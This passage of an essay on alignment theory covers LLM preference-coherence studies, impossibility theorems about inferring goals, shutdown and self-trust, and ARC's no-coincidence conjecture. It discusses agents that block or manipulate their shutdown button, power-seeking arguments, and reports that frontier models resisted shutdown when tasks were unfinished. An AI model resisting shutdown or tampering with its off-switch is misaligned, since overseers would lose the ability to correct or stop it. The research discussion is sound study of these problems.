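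The forced choice between "A" and "B" is also a problem because it imposes completeness in advance. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries, using one scale with a neutral midpoint and one without. The model ranked some countries above others when there was no midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when there was one. To find out whether that answer reflects indifference or a gap in its preferences, an experimenter would have to adapt Thornley's egg test by adding one life to one side.

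Several studies from 2026 question whether one set of utilities can describe a model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, with 50 items in each task. If a model has a single ranking plus random noise of the same kind for every item, its choices should satisfy a strong form of transitivity. For example, if it picks the first item over the second 70 percent of the time, and the second over the third 80 percent of the time, it should pick the first over the third at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule far more than noise would explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

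This does not quite refute the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because they let σ differ between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The first then beats the second almost every time but beats the third only 58 percent of the time. These preferences break the strong rule even though they come from a single set of utilities.

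A cycle of majority choices is better evidence. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) uses this weaker test for seven moral principles, requiring only that some fixed ranking agree with the model's choice at least half the time for every pair. In one case Chawla and colleagues describe, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No fixed ranking passes the test with those choices, and no values of μ and σ do either.

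Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. If a model used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and would choose B over C and C over A just as often. For the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.6 for human respondents. The higher estimates are less certain, because the method became less accurate at five rankings in tests on artificial data. Some models also had estimates above four for half-lives, which have only one correct order, so several rankings do not always mean several sets of values.

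*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that use a language model to estimate what a person wants. It tests whether a single stable utility function in dollars can reproduce the average of the model's numerical judgements. The inconsistency is a practical problem for software that acts on such estimates, but it concerns the model's estimates of someone else's preferences.

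A model can give consistent answers about its preferences without those preferences affecting what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome had been promised, comparing those written for outcomes the model ranked high with those written for outcomes it ranked low.

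The entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A plain instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8 percent, so the models were capable of better work. The promised outcomes still had some effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with one written for a competition without a sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it prefers. This weakens the inference from a fitted utility function to a goal-directed agent, at least when the task is a single piece of writing.

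In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, meaning the same mistake every time, and variance, meaning different answers on different attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, this share increased with the length of the model's reasoning. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or increased with model size.

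Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If the total error falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the variance from 0.05 to 0.03, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent. Nor does it test whether a model's preferences satisfy the axioms, since a model could give the same circular preferences every time and have no variance. Still, the result counts against a simple expectation that more capable systems will fail only by consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

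The preference studies also leave the money-pump argument largely untested. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each choice independently, so the model had no memory of its earlier answers. An agent that follows Thornley's rule could look inconsistent in such a test and still lose nothing in a real series of trades. To measure any loss, an experimenter would have to offer the trades in sequence in a single conversation and count what the model had left at the end.

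## Applying the test to impossibility theorems in alignment theory

The argument that capable agents must maximize expected utility failed because no theorem supported its first step. Alignment theorists have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no system can have every property on a given list. The proofs are valid, so any doubts are about how people apply them. For each theorem we can ask what it excludes, which premise a designer could give up, and whether real AI systems satisfy the premises.

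### Inferring goals from behaviour

One way to give an AI system the right goals is to have it infer them from people's behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Because people make mistakes, the system must also infer their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate people's goals from their errors.

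"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the scores are.

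Suppose Anna always takes cake when she could have fruit, and always takes the bus when she could walk. At least three pairs of goals and planners fit this policy:

| Planner | Score for cake and the bus | Score for fruit and walking | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest score | 1 | 0 | Anna wants cake and bus rides, and always gets what she wants |
| Picks the action with the lowest score | −1 | 0 | Anna wants to avoid cake and buses, and always fails |
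| Does the same thing whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Anna has no goals |

A friend might say that Anna wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. That is a fourth pair, which fits no better than the others. Watching Anna longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her does not help either, because speaking is also an action, and a listener who believes her has assumed that her statements reflect her goals.

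This ignorance can do harm. Suppose an assistant has to choose between cake and fruit for Anna, and one of them is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. If the assistant cannot tell which is which, tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

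Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program can reconstruct Anna's policy from any pair that fits her behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. If the shortest pair that fits her behaviour takes a million bits and the extra lines take 100, each of the three takes at most 1,000,100 bits, so they are always among the simplest explanations.

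A preference for simplicity misleads the system only if the friend's explanation is much longer than these three. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with informal arguments. The friend's explanation has to specify how strong each of Anna's biases is, and people from different cultures, or even the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as irrational. A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so if the friend's explanation is 50 bits longer, the odds against it are about 10¹⁵ to 1.

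They also proved that reversing the signs of both the goals and the planner changes the complexity very little. In the reversed version of the friend's explanation, Anna wants to be unhealthy and errs in the opposite direction. But the proof does not show which version is shorter, so under this part of the result, simplicity could still help. If the correct version were ten bits shorter, simplicity would favor it by about 1000 to 1.

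The theorem excludes any method that infers goals from behaviour without assumptions about how people err. Practical methods all make such assumptions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Anna took cake 90 percent of the time, this assumption would imply that she values cake more than fruit by ln 9, about 2.2. If she is giving in to temptation, the sign of that difference is wrong, and more data would only make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

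Armstrong and Mindermann call premises of this type normative assumptions, because no observation can establish them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by building in some of these shared assumptions, but must defend them on grounds other than observation.

### Agents that leave the shutdown button alone

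A developer who gets an agent's goals wrong will want to switch it off. Elliott Thornley, who denied that coherence theorems exist, proved three theorems about this in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). They concern an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The first theorem needs six conditions, most of which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews:

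- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whichever lottery it likes better.
- It satisfies a weak form of the independence axiom.
- It plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice.
- It does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

Under these conditions, the agent tries to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of running, and tries to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of stopping. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 4, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If interfering reduces the chance of shutdown to 10 percent, interfering raises the average to 9.4, so the agent will give up as much as 2.4 to interfere.

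The second theorem shows why a designer can rarely make an agent with complete preferences indifferent between shutting down and continuing to work. To be useful, a factory robot has to care about the difference between making 99 parts and making 101. So if it is indifferent between shutting down and making 100 parts, it will resist shutdown when it expects to make 101 and seek shutdown when it expects to make 99.

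The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent values each day's work at 99 percent of the previous day's. It would give up nearly 63 days' worth of today's output to run for another hundred days. An agent that halves the value of each successive day would give up only one day's worth, but it would be useless for any long project. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, calls this a trade-off because the qualities that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate its shutdown button.

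Thornley's own way out is to give up complete preferences. His agent has preferences between two courses of events only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Between courses of different lengths it has a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. With a suitable further principle for choosing under uncertainty, the agent compares its options separately for each length and ignores how likely each length is. The following example shows the difference, counting the parts a robot makes:

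| Option | Parts if shut down early | Parts if not | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 8 | 80 | 50% | 44 |
| Block the button | 7 | 78 | 10% | 70.9 |

An agent that maximizes the average blocks the button. Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because 8 is more than 7 and 80 is more than 78. The method depends on the small amount of work it takes to block the button. If blocking took no work, the agent would have no reason to avoid it, or to spend effort repairing a broken button. Thornley and four co-authors have trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, but these agents are far from being capable general systems.

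Other proposals drop different premises. Benavoli makes evading shutdown infinitely worse than any gain from the task, which violates the continuity axiom. According to *The Law of Stop*, this works only if the surrounding systems can cope when the agent suddenly stops. Vincent Conitzer suggests building an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. That agent can satisfy all of Thornley's conditions, and the designer relies on that goal instead of trying to remove it.

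Current language models do not strictly satisfy the conditions, because some of them have circular preferences, but they can still resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing shutdown resistance, cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on frontier models that resisted when they had unfinished tasks. A system that violates a theorem's premises can therefore still behave as the theorem describes, but predicting that behaviour requires other evidence.

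### Counting goals

Another theorem about shutdown seems to predict behavior for almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues compared an agent's goal with rearrangements of it. Suppose an agent can shut down or go on to one of two other final states, and its goal gives the three states different values. There are six ways to assign the values to the states. Shutdown gets the highest value in two of them, so in the other four the best policy is to avoid it. With 99 other final states, the best policy avoids shutdown in 99 percent of the assignments.

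The count is correct, but predicting what a particular agent will do also requires a premise about how it got its goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave. Developers do not pick goals at random, and they train systems to accept shutdown. They may fail, but evidence for that has to come from studying training. The naturalness argument similarly lacked a premise about how the parameters got their values.

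### Trusting a successor's proofs

Logicians proved the strongest impossibility result in this area long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose a system may act only after proving that the action is safe, and it is about to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

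Let T be the proof system that both of them use, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, applies to any such system that can express ordinary arithmetic:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves what ψ means, which is □ψ → φ.
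2. If T proves ψ, then T can also prove that it has done so, which is □ψ. Together with the first step, this gives a proof of φ. So □ψ implies □φ.
3. Since □φ implies φ by assumption, □ψ implies φ.
4. That is exactly what ψ means, so T has proved ψ. It follows that T proves □ψ, and by the third step, φ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

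For the successor, φ is the statement that some action a is safe. To approve the successor in general, the first system would have to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that every action is safe, including releasing a poison. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A system can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but each generation must be weaker than the last, so a chain that starts ten levels up ends after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described constructions that partly avoid this weakening.

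Although designers cannot weaken Löb's theorem, they can stop demanding a general proof. Mathematicians trust the standard axioms of arithmetic even though they cannot prove them consistent from those axioms alone. Developers do not ask for such proofs either, and decide whether to release a new model based on tests and human review.

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors replaced proof with probability in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagined a market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true. The price on day n is the probability the system assigns to the sentence that day. The system is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

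Suppose the system keeps pricing a recognizable class of sentences at 30 cents, and half of them turn out to be true. A trader who buys one share in each gains 20 cents on average, and the profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep making this mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed one by simulating all the efficient traders, giving each a limited budget, and setting each day's prices so that the traders as a group make almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders may change their orders only gradually as prices change.

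A logical inductor gradually becomes confident that its proof system will not produce a contradiction within any given number of steps, provided that the proof system is consistent. It also learns to expect that its later prices will be accurate. Neither result conflicts with Löb's theorem, because a price of 99.9 cents is not a proof. However, the inductor may be badly wrong on any particular day, and the guarantee does not set a date by which it will improve. The algorithm is also far too slow to run. Still, it shows that a system can come to trust its own reasoning without a contradiction, which the proof-based approach had put in doubt.

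### Theorems about all safe systems or all objectives

Some limits apply only to someone who asks for complete coverage. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) builds on a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin showed that for every consistent proof system there is a threshold, and the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above it. Otherwise a short program could search all proofs, find the first string with a proven complexity above, say, a billion bits, and print it. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits.

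According to the 2026 paper, no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant AI system once the systems are complex enough, however much computing power the verifier has. This rules out a verifier that approves all safe systems, but a developer needs approval only for the systems that will be used. The developer can discard a safe system that the verifier cannot certify, or design systems so that their safety is easy to prove. The theorem does not show that systems designed this way will be as capable as the ones the developer discards.

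Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound on the communication that N agents, some of them human, need to reach approximate agreement on M objectives with high probability. In this model, once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality lets the agents avoid this communication. The theorem is a good reason to be sceptical of plans to align a system with everyone about everything, but it is much less of an obstacle to a plan that selects a few objectives, such as accepting shutdown.

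### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Theorists also have intuitions they would like to turn into theorems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks by analysing their internal structure, which is possible only if such explanations exist. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

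ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates where every output comes from exactly one input. The circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit acted like a random rearrangement of all the possible strings, each of these inputs would produce an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that none of them does is about

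(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 5 this is about 10⁻¹⁴, and for n = 10 it is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway, and for one of them the reason is obvious. That circuit flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros always produces an output that ends in ones.

The conjecture states that such reasons always exist and that a computer can check them quickly. More precisely, there is an algorithm V whose running time grows only as a power of the size of its input, such that:

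- For every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string w, whose length also grows only as a power of the size of C, with V(C, w) = 1.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such string exists.

The advice string serves as the explanation. It does not have to be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has the property with probability 1/e, or about 37 percent, by the same estimate as before. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, but the most natural explanation, that the first n bits never change, applies equally to those that lack it.

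Like naturalness, the conjecture treats an unlikely result as a sign of hidden structure. But ARC specifies how to generate a random circuit, so "unlikely" has a definite meaning here. Jacob Hilton, also at ARC, writes that the hope is to decide which coincidences should surprise us by using "the complexity of the statement rather than mathematical taste". Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten should be true by accident, and those ten need no explanation.

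### What would refute the conjecture

A refutation would have to show that every fast algorithm V fails, either because V accepts too many random circuits or because some circuit has the property but V accepts no short advice string for it. Neyman points out that the refutation need not exhibit a particular circuit. Exhibiting one would be awkward, since a proof that the circuit has the property might itself serve as the explanation.

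The conjecture is closely related to a central question in complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which a "no" has one. ARC shows that deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as any question in coNP. Given any circuit D that takes n bits x and returns 0 or 1, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves the strings x, y and z unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z consists of zeros, the output ends in zeros only if D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never returns 1, and checking that is a standard coNP problem.

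If the 99 percent in the conjecture were 100 percent, the conjecture would be that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC's version is much weaker, but refuting it would still be a major result if random circuits rarely have the property. In that case, the conjecture would hold if NP equalled coNP, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P, the class of questions a computer can answer quickly, differs from NP. If random circuits often had the property, the conjecture would fail for a less interesting reason. Hilton says that ARC would then have to abandon it, because the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

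The conjecture may be impossible to prove even if it is true. ARC thinks it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted it. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This gives opponents more statements to try to refute, but it does not settle whether the conjecture is true.

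The evidence so far is modest. ARC's researchers experimented with small reversible circuits, and Neyman reports that in those with the property, the reason was immediately evident, but large circuits could be different. Stating the intuition precisely has still been useful, because researchers can now propose a specific verifier and look for circuits on which it fails. ARC discarded its first version of the statement, about circuits that always output 1, partly because a verifier could pass the test just by trying a few random inputs.

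The Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's whole agenda. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a substantial reason, ARC might lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanations it is looking for, and change direction. By contrast, few of the physicists who relied on naturalness said in advance what would make them give it up.

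### How researchers choose formal problems

By 2025 ARC was working mainly on a more concrete goal, which was to predict a neural network's average behaviour at least as well as testing it on random inputs does (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025, *Competing with sampling*). If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it. An estimate based on the network's internal structure might still reveal the danger.

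ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, and its matching sampling principle holds that there is always one that performs at least as well as random sampling. The term has no formal definition, but roughly, a mechanistic estimate is made without assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour.

ARC looked for a purely formal property to use in place of the missing definition. The expected squared error of random sampling falls in proportion to 1/t after t samples, so the sum of these errors over all t is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum of its errors is finite. Its researchers found estimators with this property for several problems, including estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

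Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) verified in Lean and reported on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. It directly disproves only a related conjecture about a simplified model of computation, but this makes the main conjecture very likely false. The formal property had a second defect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points more evenly than chance would, often have a finite total without being mechanistic. The property was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for what ARC wanted. The counterexample does not affect the no-coincidence conjecture, and ARC regards it as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle.

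The work took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call it "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", mainly because they should have expected AI systems to be able to solve such a well-defined problem soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. The lesson is sensible, but it makes judgement about which problems to pose more important, because AI systems can now do more of the work that follows.

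Other researchers have argued more directly about how much elegance to expect. In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo described a mindset common among alignment theorists, that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. He asked whether intelligence is like momentum, which a short formula captures exactly, or like an organism's fitness, which is a useful concept but depends on countless details of its environment. Ngo was sceptical of the first view. John Wentworth made the opposite case in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He argued that a rough definition of a goal fails when a powerful system optimizes for it, because the system finds the cases where the definition differs from the goal. He concluded that theorists should look for definitions exact enough to still work under that optimization.

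Wentworth's argument supports precise definitions, but a precise definition could be very long. None of the theorems above implies that a good definition of alignment must be short. If Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right, any definition that separates human goals from human errors will contain a lot of detail. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which presents one researcher's opinions, notes that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well. It favors systems that defer to the user's later judgement on hard questions, so that the user supplies the detail instead of the definition.

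The theorems do not require a single theory of agency either. Thornley's agents have gaps in their preferences, a logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, and Löb's theorem applies to systems that act only on proofs. A theorist can use different models for different purposes without contradiction, so unification is an aesthetic criterion by the definitions used here.

Both preferences are worth keeping as heuristics. A short definition is easier to check for mistakes, and a theorist can prove more with it. A general theory of agency might apply to systems that nobody has built yet, while a theory fitted to today's language models could become useless when their design changes. These are reasons to try simple ideas first, but they do not justify rejecting a safety method because its definition is long or trusting one because its mathematics is elegant.

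A heuristic is also safer if its users decide in advance what would count against it. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. It expects good toy examples to be a major advance and says that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".
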